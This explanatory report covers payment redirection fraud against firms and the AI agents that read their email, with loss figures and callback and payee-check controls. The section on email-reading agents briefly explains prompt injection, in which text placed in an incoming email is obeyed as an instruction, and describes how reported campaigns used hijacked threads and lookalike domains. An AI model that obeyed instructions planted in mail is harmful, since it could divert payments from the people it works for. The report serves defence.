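# Payment redirection fraud against AI agents that read email

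## What is payment redirection fraud, and where do AI agents meet it?

In payment redirection fraud, a criminal deceives a payer into sending money to a bank account that the criminal controls. Most victims are organisations, and most of the deception happens by email. The money is usually a sum that the organisation owes, or believes it owes, to a supplier. In the simplest form of the fraud, the criminal falsely claims that the supplier has changed banks and provides new account details. The criminal does not have to plant malicious software or break into the payer's systems, because an authorised employee who believes the message makes the payment through the ordinary channels.

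The FBI counts these cases as business email compromise (BEC), its category for fraud in which a criminal uses a hijacked or impersonated business email account to obtain a payment or data. Victims report billions of dollars in BEC losses each year. Other terms, such as invoice fraud, mandate fraud and CEO fraud, refer to overlapping subsets of these cases.

For most of the fraud's history, criminals had to convince a human reader. Software companies now sell AI agents that open a firm's email, pick out the invoices and prepare entries in the accounts, as well as general assistants that work in their owner's inbox and browser. Where an agent encounters the fraud depends on which part of the payment process it handles.

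### How a firm pays an invoice

In an invented example, a firm owes $48,000 to a machine parts supplier it has used for years. The supplier's invoice arrives by email as a PDF and goes to accounts payable, the function that checks and pays suppliers' invoices. In the manual routine described by Gestisoft, a consultancy that works with Microsoft's accounting software, someone downloads the file and types the supplier, the amounts, the ledger account and the due date into the accounting program. A colleague reviews the entry. Once it is approved, the invoice is posted, which means it is recorded in the books as a debt.

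Before approving a payment, the firm needs to confirm that it owes the money. A common test is three-way matching, which Stoneridge Software's *Automate the Gaps* describes as a match between invoice, purchase order and receipt. Suppose the firm ordered 400 parts at $120 each, the warehouse recorded receiving 400 parts, and the invoice is for $48,000. The three documents agree, so the debt is genuine, but the match doesn't show where the money should go.

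That information is in the vendor master file, the payer's record of each supplier, which includes its address, its tax number and the bank account that receives payments. On a fixed day, perhaps once a week, the firm does a payment run. The accounting program finds every posted invoice that is due, takes the amount from the invoice and the account number from the master file, and produces a batch of transfers. Someone with authority releases the batch, and the bank sends the money.

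So the amount and the destination reach the bank by separate routes. A large invoice attracts scrutiny, but a change to a supplier's bank details looks like routine record-keeping. If the change is fraudulent, it diverts every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices. Many firms therefore phone the supplier on a number already on file before making such a change, a practice known as callback verification.

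Firms had automated parts of this routine before language models arrived. Microsoft's *Automate your Accounts Payable process with invoice capture* describes one such system, which uses optical character recognition (software that turns an image of a page into text) to extract the important data from a scanned invoice. The system then matches the invoice with purchase orders and flags exceptions and errors, and employees route it for approval through rule-based workflows. Such software looks for expected items in an expected type of document, so a person has to deal with a covering note about a change of bank.

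### How the fraud enters

On Tuesday, with the $48,000 invoice approved and the payment run set for Friday, the invented firm receives an email. It appears to come from the supplier's accounts clerk, refers to the outstanding invoice and gives a new bank account for the payment. The debt is real. The parts arrived, the price is right and the invoice has passed its match. If someone at the firm copies the new account number into the vendor master file, Friday's run will send the $48,000 to a stranger and the supplier will go unpaid.

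Criminals have several ways of making such a message believable, and they leave different traces for a careful reader to find.

A lookalike sender may register a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) that differs slightly from the supplier's, or put a trusted name in the display field above an unrelated address. A reader can catch this by checking the full address, but people in a busy office seldom do, and many email programs show the name more prominently than the address.

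A criminal who hijacks a supplier's mailbox writes from the supplier's real address, so the payer can't detect the fraud by checking the address. Kyle Eaton, of the email security company Sublime Security, describes thread hijacking, in which the attacker finds an existing conversation in the compromised inbox and uses it to deliver the fraud. The payer then sees the real sender, the real message history and perhaps a real invoice number, and only the payment details are false. Inspecting the message more closely may not help, so the firm has to contact the supplier another way.

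In executive impersonation, a fraudster sends accounts payable a message that seems to come from the chief executive or finance director and tells them to settle an invoice. The debt and the supplier relationship may both be invented, so the invoice would often fail a three-way match. The fraud depends on staff skipping the match because they think a senior executive ordered the payment.

### From two victims to a million emails

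The best-known prosecution for payment redirection fraud involved a real supplier and money the victims owed it. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian citizen, took part in a scheme that obtained more than $120 million from two American technology companies, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors did not name the companies in the charges, but Google and Facebook later confirmed they were the victims. Both regularly bought computer hardware from the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta Computer.

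Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the manufacturer's name and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees of the two companies then received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff, with instructions to send the money they owed the manufacturer to those accounts. He moved the money to banks in several other countries. To explain the large transfers, he gave the banks forged invoices, contracts and letters with false signatures and company stamps. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in March 2019. That December, a federal judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution.

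Two of the most technically capable companies in the world kept making fraudulent payments for about two years. Their engineering skill made little difference. The goods and the supplier were real and the account holder's name looked right, so a check on whether the money was due would have found no problem.

Rimasauskas targeted two companies whose purchasing he knew something about. A campaign that Microsoft detected between 3 and 5 August 2026 used similar methods in bulk. The attacker sent more than a million emails, 87.7% of them to users in the United States, through accounts at several outside email delivery services. In each email, the attacker posed as a senior executive of the recipient's company, according to most reports the chief executive, and told the accounts payable department to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000 through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the American network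 for transfers between bank accounts.

The invoice was for an annual subscription to ServiceNow, a large business software company that was not involved in the fraud. It had ServiceNow's logo and itemised charges, and it named the target company and its executive as the customer. Below it, the attacker had added a fake earlier exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase and how to handle the bill. The supposed president's address used a domain resembling ServiceNow's, which the attacker had registered on 31 July, three days before the campaign began.

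Eaton examined attacks that used the same lookalike domain. In Eaton's example, the fake thread had four messages, in which the invoice was announced, confirmed, chased as late and finally approved by someone posing as an employee of the target. The attacker had attached a W-9, the form American suppliers use to provide their taxpayer details, filled in with public information about ServiceNow. Its revision history showed that someone had first completed it for a different company. Eaton found the same base document behind several other attacks, each impersonating a different supplier, which suggests a reusable kit more than a single well-researched operation.

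The campaign thus combined an impersonated executive with a lookalike supplier and used a paper trail to connect them. Microsoft noted that the "forwarded" messages in that trail lacked the header data real ones carry, and that display names did not match the sending addresses. It also noted that the story contradicted itself, because the executive had asked the supplier to write directly to accounts payable, yet the invoice came from the executive. A person with time and a reason to look could spot any of these flaws.

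Both investigators thought the attacker had used generative AI to write the material. Microsoft pointed to long explanatory comments in the emails' code and to the uniform template, but cautioned that such signs do not establish how much of the content AI produced. Eaton was more confident because labels between the messages of the false thread looked like remnants of a prompt to a language model. These labels are better evidence than Microsoft's indicators, which included the em dash, a mark that many human writers use.

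Microsoft did not say how many firms paid, so the million emails measure the attacker's effort but not the damage. Its advice deals mainly with the mail system: authenticating senders, blocking impersonation, and removing bad messages after delivery. Microsoft and Sublime Security both sell products for these purposes. Microsoft's list includes no checks on the payment itself, such as calling the supplier or the executive who had supposedly approved it.

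### What an email-reading agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act through tools, which are functions the model can request. These might search a mailbox, open an attachment, forward a message or change a field in a supplier's record. The software gives the model a goal, material to work on and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

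An email-reading agent reads messages and attachments and can act through tools, for example by forwarding mail, editing records or preparing payments. How much harm it can do depends on which tools it has. An agent that can only summarise the inbox may repeat a false claim to its owner, but it cannot pay anyone itself. If the same model can write to the vendor master file, it can copy that false claim into the accounts.

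Older invoice software that extracts a fixed set of fields cannot act on a sentence about a new bank account. An AI agent can read the sentence, match it to the right supplier and, if it has the tool, change the account details. This flexibility makes agents useful to offices that want to hand over such work, but the fraud succeeds when an agent makes the change at a fraudster's request.

A weakness specific to language models is that they receive both the owner's instructions and the contents of incoming emails as text, and have to work out which text to obey. In a prompt injection, someone places text in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. An outsider who can email the inbox can therefore try to give the agent orders without access to the owner's account. Developers train models to resist this and add other safeguards. In its guidance for ChatGPT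 agent, an earlier product, OpenAI advised users to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." Such a broad request leaves the model to decide what in the inbox counts as a task.

The email about the $48,000 uses plain deception rather than prompt injection. It makes a false statement but gives the agent no hidden instructions. It is addressed to whoever handles the supplier's account and would read the same to a human clerk. An agent might resist every attempt to give it orders and still believe that the supplier had changed banks.

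### Agents on sale in 2026

Microsoft's Payables Agent is the product closest to the accounts payable desk. It works inside Dynamics 365 Business Central, an accounting and management program, and Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* sets out its duties in some detail. Without asking anyone, the agent can:

- monitor a designated mailbox for invoices in PDF form;
- extract the amounts, dates, line items and supplier details;
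- match the invoice to a supplier already on record;
- suggest the ledger accounts to which each line belongs;
- create a draft purchase invoice.

The agent must get human approval before it creates a new supplier record or converts a draft into a purchase invoice, both of which Microsoft classes as high-risk actions. It never posts an invoice automatically, and it stops and asks for help when it cannot identify a supplier or classify an invoice line.

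To match an invoice to a supplier, the agent first looks for an official number, such as a VAT registration. It can also compare names and addresses, and if exact matching fails, it can use AI to search past transactions and the supplier list. These methods identify the supplier named on the invoice, but not who sent it. Having a person approve new suppliers also offers limited protection, because payment redirection usually exploits the payer's existing relationship with a company.

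Human review of incoming emails is optional. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* describes a checkbox that requires users to look at each message before the agent drafts anything from it. The Microsoft FAQ recommends a dedicated address for invoices, partly to help ensure that the agent processes only legitimate ones. A dedicated address keeps other correspondence away from the agent, but a criminal who learns the address, which firms have to give to every supplier, can still write to it.

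The agent has its own user account in Business Central, so the records show which actions it took. By default, it can access only the data and functions it needs to process supplier invoices. Administrators cannot edit this default permission set, but Microsoft says they can copy it, change the copy and assign it to the agent along with other permission sets. To know what its agent can access, a firm therefore needs to check its own settings as well as the product description. Neither document mentions suppliers' bank details or the payment run. Microsoft reports that it tested the agent with malicious invoices and manipulation attempts, but it gives no results.

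OpenAI's dots, by contrast, are general assistants with no special role in finance. *Introducing dots*, published by OpenAI on 29 September 2026, calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything." CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed scheduling, travel arrangements, budgeting and writing software among their tasks. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot has its own computer, works in the apps its owner connects and keeps working between conversations. Dots may reach an office without the finance department deciding to adopt them, because since 18 November they have been available by default in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opts out. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

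The owner decides much of what a dot may do unsupervised. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. For connected apps in ChatGPT generally, OpenAI offers permission levels that run from reading, through low-risk actions, to all actions. OpenAI's guidance lists actions that may need additional review, including sending an email, editing a record and making a financial transaction. Whether they need it also depends on the app, the provider's permissions and the workspace's policies. ChatGPT can also refuse some requests instead of asking for approval.

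The rule is firmer for purchases. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets a dot help buy things with its owner's payment card. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the owner reviews the items and the total, chooses the card and approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Wallet was at first open only to Pro subscribers in the United States, and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported its extension to Plus users there in December. It handles card purchases, whereas the frauds described above moved money by bank transfer. OpenAI told customers that they would eventually be able to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period that they had approved beforehand.

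Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with its owner's saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the owner approves only the sign-in. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies. OpenAI says that the model never sees the password when the owner uses the password manager 1Password, but a signed-in session on an accounting site is valuable even without the password. Xcelcor also reports that OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

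An accounts team might also use OpenAI's workspace agents. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says that a team can build an agent once and share it, and that the agent can prepare reports or respond to messages while nobody is at a desk. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something in a connected system need human approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can configure this. An employee who builds an agent to save the team time may therefore also decide how often it must ask for approval.

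| Product | What it can do without approval | What needs approval | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payables Agent | Read the mailbox, extract invoice data, match the supplier, draft the invoice | Creating a supplier, converting a draft, posting | Administrators can widen the agent's access to data and functions |
| Dots | Whatever the owner has allowed, subject to OpenAI's checks | Signing in with a saved login and each Wallet purchase; possibly sending email or editing records | The owner, within workspace policy |
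| Workspace agents | Read the data that its apps and settings make available | By default, any action that changes a connected system | The agent's author, within workspace controls |

In their ordinary settings, then, these products involve a person at some point between receiving the email and making the payment. That person's task varies a good deal, as the example of the invented firm shows.

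If the firm uses Payables Agent with its default permissions and Tuesday's email is a short note with no attachment, the agent will not process it, because it only processes emails with a PDF. The note stays in the mailbox for an employee. Changing a supplier's bank account is also not one of the agent's documented functions, so an employee still decides whether to do it.

Suppose an employee has connected a dot to the mailbox and the accounting program and asked it to keep supplier records up to date. The note clearly falls within that request. Depending on its permissions, the dot might update the account number itself or prepare the change and ask the employee to confirm it. The confirmation would show that a person agreed to the change, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. An employee who has only the dot's proposal and the email behind it knows no more about who owns the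 account than the clerk who used to open the mail.

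## How much money is lost, and what do the figures measure?

The most often quoted figure for this fraud comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's website for reporting online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 24,768 BEC complaints and $3,046,598,558 in losses, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost complainants more. BEC made up about 2.5% of the roughly one million complaints IC3 received in 2025, but almost 15% of the reported losses.

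| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2,946,830,270 | about $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2,770,151,146 | about $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3,046,598,558 | about $123,000 |

BEC complaints rose by about 16% between 2024 and 2025 and losses by 10%, so the average loss per complaint fell for the second year running. Losses in 2025 were only 3% higher than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same two years, losses reported to IC3 from all crimes grew from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion, so BEC losses, though still large, became a smaller share of the total. The average is a poor guide to a typical case because a single $6 million transfer adds as much to the total as about 50 average complaints.

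Most victims pay through ordinary banking channels. Wire transfers and ACH payments make up 86% of the transaction types that BEC complainants reported to the FBI, counted by number of reports rather than dollars. Victims who pay this way have some hope of recovering the money, because it first arrives in a bank account, where the bank can freeze it.

### Freezing a transfer before the money moves on

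The FBI calls its procedure for freezing stolen funds the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim first asks the bank that sent the money for a recall and a letter of indemnity, which protects a bank that returns the funds. The victim then files a complaint with IC3 that includes the full details of the transaction. If the complaint meets certain criteria, IC3's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account.

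By then the criminal may have sent the money to a second account, which the FBI calls a "second hop". If the victim or the bank can supply details of that transfer, the team sends further requests to the next bank. When the money has gone abroad, the team works with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, and with the FBI's overseas offices and foreign police.

In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals tried to steal a total of $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. An FBI brochure gives the attempted losses for domestic cases, and subtracting these from the total leaves the attempted losses for international cases.

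| Kill chain cases, 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The international cases were few but averaged about $1 million each, more than four times the domestic average.

The 58% does not measure a BEC victim's chance of getting the money back. The team also handles technical support scams and account takeovers, in which a criminal gets into the victim's own bank account, and the FBI says both made up more of the team's work in 2025 than before. Even if all 3,900 incidents had been BEC, they would have been fewer than one in six of the year's BEC complaints. The incidents probably under-represent victims who noticed the fraud late or left out the transaction details. A freeze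 also only stops the money from moving, and returning it to its owner is a further step.

The rate was higher in 2024, when the team froze $561.6 million across 3,020 cases, about two-thirds of the money at stake, according to CyberInsider, which reported that the cases were mainly BEC. The drop to 58% may be partly due to a change in the kinds of crime involved. The FBI says one account takeover can produce 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks, which must be harder to trace than a single wire. The published totals do not separate BEC from other crimes, so they do not show whether the odds got worse for BEC victims. The FBI's closest figure for organisations alone covers critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals, manufacturers and government offices. Banks froze 56% of the $261 million at stake in those 655 incidents.

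Speed matters because a bank can freeze only the money that is still in the account. In one case in the FBI's report, people buying a home in August 2025 wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. The buyers told their bank, and the attorneys tried unsuccessfully to reach the receiving bank. When the Recovery Asset Team sent its request, the receiving bank replied that the whole sum was still there and on hold.

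The other case began in March 2025, when a home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The team had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also the victim of an overpayment scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the new transfer and alerted the bank in Oregon, which issued a recall.

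An ordinary supplier payment gives the criminal much more time to move the money. If the invented firm from the previous section sends its $48,000 to a stranger on Friday, its books show the invoice as paid, while the supplier sees only that a customer is a little late. Neither has an obvious reason to call until the supplier starts chasing the debt, perhaps weeks later. By then the criminal has had time to pass the money through several accounts.

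### What the FBI's category leaves in and leaves out

The $3.05 billion is a poor fit for payment redirection fraud in two respects, and they pull in opposite directions.

The FBI's BEC category is wider than payment redirection fraud, and it covers individuals as well as businesses, which is why it includes the home buyers above. The edition of the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* notice with data to the end of 2022 reports 2,284 victims that year in cases connected with real estate, with losses of $446.1 million. Many of these victims were private buyers making the largest payment of their lives, with no accounts payable department or vendor master file. According to the same notice, some BEC involves no request for a transfer, because the criminal wants employees' personal information or tax forms. The FBI publishes no separate figure for changed bank details, so its data don't show how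 much of the $3.05 billion was money that organisations owed to real suppliers.

The figures are also incomplete because IC3 learns only of cases that people report. Insurance Journal (2025), covering the previous annual report, relayed the FBI's caution that many incidents and losses go unreported. A firm has little reason to file a complaint if it has recovered its money or doesn't want its customers to hear of the mistake.

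Classification also makes the figures less precise, because each complaint gets a single crime type even though one fraud may involve a phishing email, a data breach and a diverted payment. IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate", assign the type and adjust the loss, and the FBI warns that these details can change as an investigation proceeds. Some victims file twice, and analysts remove duplicate losses as far as they can. Year-to-year comparisons are reasonably sound as long as reporting and classification practices stay much the same, but the total for any year could be much too high or too low.

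### Why the FBI also has a figure of $55 billion

News reports and sales material often use a much larger number. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), subtitled "The $55 Billion Scam", gives a worldwide total of $55,499,915,582 across 305,033 incidents from October 2013 to December 2023. The total combines complaints to IC3 with reports from law enforcement and filings by financial institutions. Victims' complaints to IC3 account for about $21.7 billion of it, or 39%.

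It is also a total of *exposed* loss, which an older edition of the FBI's *Business Email Compromise*, with figures to the end of 2021, defines as including "both actual and attempted loss". The invented firm's $48,000 would count as exposed even if a bank had stopped the transfer.

By a rough calculation, losses for 2023 are more than 50% higher under the broader measure than in the annual figures. The edition with data to December 2022 had a running total of $50.87 billion. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones leaves about $4.63 billion and 27,115 incidents for 2023, assuming that the FBI made no large corrections to earlier years. The annual figures for 2023 are $2.95 billion and 21,489 complaints.

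The 2024 notice also reports that exposed losses increased by 9% between December 2022 and December 2023. This is growth in the running total, which can only go up unless the FBI revises it. It does not mean that criminals stole 9% more in 2023 than in 2022.

### How many organisations meet the fraud

The Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate treasury and finance staff, instead measures whether organisations encountered the fraud at all. In January 2026 it surveyed 465 treasury practitioners about 2025. The association's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations experienced attempted or actual payments fraud and that 74% were affected by BEC.

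Both percentages include attempts that failed, so an organisation that deleted one fake invoice counts the same as one that lost a million dollars. The 74% may also not be a share of all respondents. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026), the chart that shows BEC at nearly 75% covers only organisations that experienced payments fraud. If the 74% has the same base, BEC reached about 56% of all respondents, and "three in four organizations" would be an overstatement.

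Two other answers are closer to payment redirection. Among organisations that experienced payments fraud, 33% named manipulated instructions for ACH or wire transfers as a source, and 26% named invoice fraud. The invoice fraud figure was 40% among large organisations with more than 100 payment accounts, but the association advises caution because this group is small. Respondents could choose several answers, so the percentages for the two sources cannot be added.

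The survey and the FBI appear to conflict over how the money moves because they measure different things. In the survey, 49% of organisations linked BEC to wire transfers, 34% to ACH debits, 33% to checks and 31% to ACH credits. These figures cover the methods fraudsters targeted, including in failed attempts, while the FBI's 86% describes how complainants reported losing money. Fraudsters may often target checks but complete fewer BEC thefts that way, though neither source tests this.

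Among organisations that experienced payments fraud, 48% of those with annual revenue below $1 billion lost money, compared with 66% of the larger ones. Of the affected organisations, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of their lost funds and 20% recovered nothing. Smaller organisations did worse, with 24% recovering nothing and another 24% recovering less than a tenth. These results cover every kind of payments fraud, including stolen and altered checks, which remain the most common target. The association states that 20 of every 100 attempts succeed. That figure is weak evidence of how often a fraudulent email works, because treasurers can report only the attempts they know about, and a mail filter may have removed many more.

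### A narrower count from British banks

The British data match payment redirection fraud most closely. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, has a separate category for payments diverted from a legitimate payee, called invoice and mandate scams. UK Finance's members, who supply the figures, confirmed 2,305 cases in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million.

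Businesses and other organisations accounted for 1,217 of those cases and £28 million, or 68%, of the money lost. Their average loss was about £23,000, far below the FBI's $123,000. Part of the gap is probably because banks record every confirmed case their customers report, while the FBI's figure includes only losses that victims thought were worth a complaint. The 1,217 cases involved 2,092 separate payments, as one would expect when a false account number stays in a payer's records.

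UK Finance counts executive impersonation separately, as CEO scams, and recorded 197 cases in 2025, with losses of £5.6 million. The two categories together total about £47 million, far less than the FBI's $3.05 billion, even allowing for the larger American economy. The British figures cover only what UK Finance's contributing members report. They include money that banks later recovered but exclude attempts that caused no loss. Each defrauded account is one case, so a firm that loses money from two accounts counts as two cases.

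Unlike American losses, British losses to invoice and mandate scams have fallen, by 40% since 2020, when they stood at £68.8 million. The number of cases has halved. UK Finance credits the industry's investment in prevention and customer education, and suggests that payee name checks and warnings during payment help to catch this kind of fraud. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the annual totals cannot show which measure reduced losses, or whether criminals instead moved to investment and purchase scams, where losses reached record levels in 2025.

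UK Finance reports that victims got back 48% of the money lost to invoice and mandate scams in 2025. This figure combines money recovered from the criminal's account with refunds that banks paid from their own funds, so it is not comparable with the FBI's 58%. Organisations got back 38% of their losses and individuals 71%, partly because reimbursement rules exclude larger businesses.

### What "AI related" means in the FBI's data

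The 2025 report has a chapter on artificial intelligence, so it is an obvious place to look for losses caused by deceived agents. IC3 labeled 22,364 complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud made up $632 million of that. BEC accounted for 135 of the complaints and $30,256,592 of the losses, or about 0.5% of all BEC complaints and 1% of all BEC losses.

The chapter is about criminals who use AI. Its BEC examples are chat generators used to write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, and cloned voices used to request wire payments. The 135 complaints are likely to be a severe undercount even of this kind of fraud, because IC3 applies the descriptor only when the information in a complaint refers to AI, and the recipient of a well-written email usually cannot tell whether AI wrote it. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment fraud do not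 realise how much AI may be involved.

A complaint about an agent that accepted false bank details might receive the same descriptor, since the definition requires only a reference to AI. The FBI has no separate descriptor for such cases, so the complaint would be counted in a total that comes largely from fake investment videos and synthetic voices. UK Finance's categories and the survey's list of fraud sources also don't distinguish payments prepared by a clerk from those prepared by software.

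These figures also exclude any losses through OpenAI's dots, because the newest cover 2025 and those agents launched in September 2026. Any such losses would first appear in the FBI's annual report on 2026, grouped with all other BEC losses.

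## How do organisations verify a change of bank details, and how well does it work?

Before a firm changes a supplier's bank details, someone should phone the supplier to confirm the change. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* advises companies to verify any change to invoices, bank details or contact information, and to phone the requester before acting on an emailed request for payment. Banks give business customers the same advice in more detail. Most treasury staff say their organisations follow it, but direct measurements of how much fraud it stops are hard to find.

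### The callback, step by step

On Tuesday the invented firm received an email with a new account number for its supplier, and on Friday it is due to pay that supplier $48,000. Two American banks have published advice that covers this situation, BOK Financial's *Human behavior as a layer of defense* and U.S. Bank's *Proactive ways to fight vendor fraud* (2023). Put together, their steps for the firm's staff are:

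1. Hold the change. The old account number stays in the vendor master file, and no money moves on the new instructions until someone has made the call.
2. Take the phone number from existing records, ideally a master directory of numbers that the firm has already verified, and ignore any number in the email.
3. Ask for a known contact. The firm records in advance which people at the supplier can confirm a change, and regularly checks that their details are still right.
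4. Have the contact confirm that the supplier asked for the change and that the new account number is correct.
5. Log who made the call, when they made it and what the contact confirmed.
6. Have a second employee confirm the callback before anyone enters the new number.

Checking the account number matters even if the supplier really is changing banks. In the Association for Financial Professionals survey, 39% of organisations said they still receive genuine emails that fraudsters have intercepted. If the clerk asks only whether the supplier has a new bank, the contact may truthfully say yes even though the number in the email belongs to someone else. It is safer for the contact to read out the number than to confirm one the clerk reads, because a busy person can easily agree to digits without checking them.

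BOK Financial describes the check as a 60-second call. Reaching the right person can take much longer. If the contact is away until Monday, the firm will have to leave the invoice out of Friday's payment run and pay the supplier a few days late.

### Why the call has to bypass the email

A criminal who has hijacked a supplier's mailbox can read and answer whatever the payer sends there. U.S. Bank describes a publicly reported case in which a fraudster posing as a university's construction company asked to change the account for a payment of nearly $2 million. University employees tried to verify the change, as instructed, but they used the compromised email, so the fraudster confirmed it. The university found out days later that the construction company had received nothing.

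Phoning to verify new bank details doesn't help if the number comes from the email requesting the change. One respondent to the Association for Financial Professionals' survey described a fraudster who posed as a client and emailed new bank details. Accounts payable called the number in the email, and the person who answered confirmed the change. The payment still went to the right account, because the firm's system failed to record the new details correctly. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the firm sent a wire, which came back because the fraudulent account could not accept wires.

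The callback works because the payer contacts the supplier by a route that the sender of the email did not supply and probably does not control. The FBI's advice (2024) is looser, recommending "secondary channels" or two-factor authentication for verifying account changes without specifying a phone call. NVB's *Best Practices for Businesses to Detect the BEC Scam* (2023), another bank's guide, tells businesses to confirm an emailed request by phone and a phoned or faxed request by email, using contact details they already know to be correct. Confirming by email is weaker, since a criminal who phones accounts payable may also control the supplier's mailbox. Calling the number on file covers emailed requests and, if the payer hangs up first, phoned ones too.

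NVB also lists changes in a supplier's habits that should prompt a call, such as a request for a wire from a company that has always taken checks, or a contact who suddenly wants to use a personal email address. A request without these signs still needs a call, because a hijacker can copy the supplier's usual habits from old messages.

Some firms try to remove email from the process. The Atlanta Fed's *You can deploy 19th century technology against 21st century scourge* (2021) reported that some corporate treasurers had prohibited payment requests by email, or set up secure web portals where suppliers update their own bank details. A portal makes a forged email less useful, but the security of the account number then depends on the supplier's login, so the payer has to be as careful about password resets and new users as it was about changes of bank details.

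### Dual control, waiting periods and notices

Under dual control, one person enters a change or payment and a different person approves it. BOK Financial recommends separating the two roles for all ACH and wire payments. Provident Bank also recommends that two people approve changes to suppliers' account details. Checking the change of details is more likely to stop this fraud than checking the payment, because once a false account number is in the vendor master file, a payment to it looks routine.

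A second approver adds little if both people rely on the same email. In another case from the Association for Financial Professionals' survey, a scammer took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed every normal approval step. The scammer also asked to change the supplier's bank details, and someone entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it. The approvals failed because they checked only whether the paperwork was in order. An approver who asks for the callback log sees evidence from outside the mailbox.

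Many firms require a senior manager's approval only for payments above a certain amount, and U.S. Bank suggests setting such thresholds according to risk. These thresholds suit large one-off payments better than changes of bank details. If the invented firm's threshold were $50,000, it would send the $48,000 without a senior manager's approval, and next month's payment to the same false account as well. The firm should require a second approval for the change itself, however small the next invoice is.

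A waiting period delays the first payment to a new account by a set number of days. The Association for Financial Professionals advises organisations to set standard payment times and says that more time before a payment can help prevent fraud, but it gives no figures. A delay does not reveal fraud by itself. U.S. Bank describes a corporation that wired a six-figure sum to a fraudster after a false change of details. The corporation and its real supplier took nearly a month to discover the fraud, and by then the money was unrecoverable. A three-day wait would not have prevented the loss unless someone had used it to call the supplier.

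The firm can use the time to notify the supplier's old contact that it has received a request to change the account. For large or risky payments, U.S. Bank recommends that staff ask the main contact afterwards whether the money arrived. Asking then can still shorten that month to a day or two, which improves the odds of a freeze, but a notice before payment could prevent the loss. Neither message should go only to the email address that requested the change, because a hijacker could delete it or reply to it. Evidence for such notices is limited to advice of this kind.

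BOK Financial also recommends comparing bank statements with the firm's own records every day, which can expose a transfer that nobody at the firm authorised. The comparison is much less useful against payment redirection, because the transfer matches an approved invoice and the account number in the master file.

### Payee name checks

When a payer enters a name and an account number, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank, which knows who holds the account, whether the two belong together. Payers cannot run this check themselves. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists the four possible answers: match, close match, no match, and verification not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name registered to the account.

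If an email gives a supplier's name with someone else's account number, a check of the name against the account should return "no match". Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes this substitution as the kind of fraud the service can stop.

The service became mandatory in the euro area on 9 October 2025, under the name Verification of Payee. The legal text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (2024), requires the payer's bank to make the check before letting the payer authorise the transfer, whichever channel the payer uses. If the result is anything other than a match, the bank must warn the payer that the money may reach someone other than the intended recipient, according to *Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)* from Betaalvereniging, the Dutch payments association.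 The payer can still go ahead. The regulation also lets business customers opt out of the check when they submit many payments as one package, which is how a payment run usually reaches the bank. A firm that has opted out would need to check a new account separately before adding it to the master file.

By April 2026, 2,768 payment providers had joined the scheme, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). The British equivalent, Confirmation of Payee, is several years older. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* puts its coverage at more than 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, Britain's main instant payment system. Banks were making over 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025, according to *Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report*.

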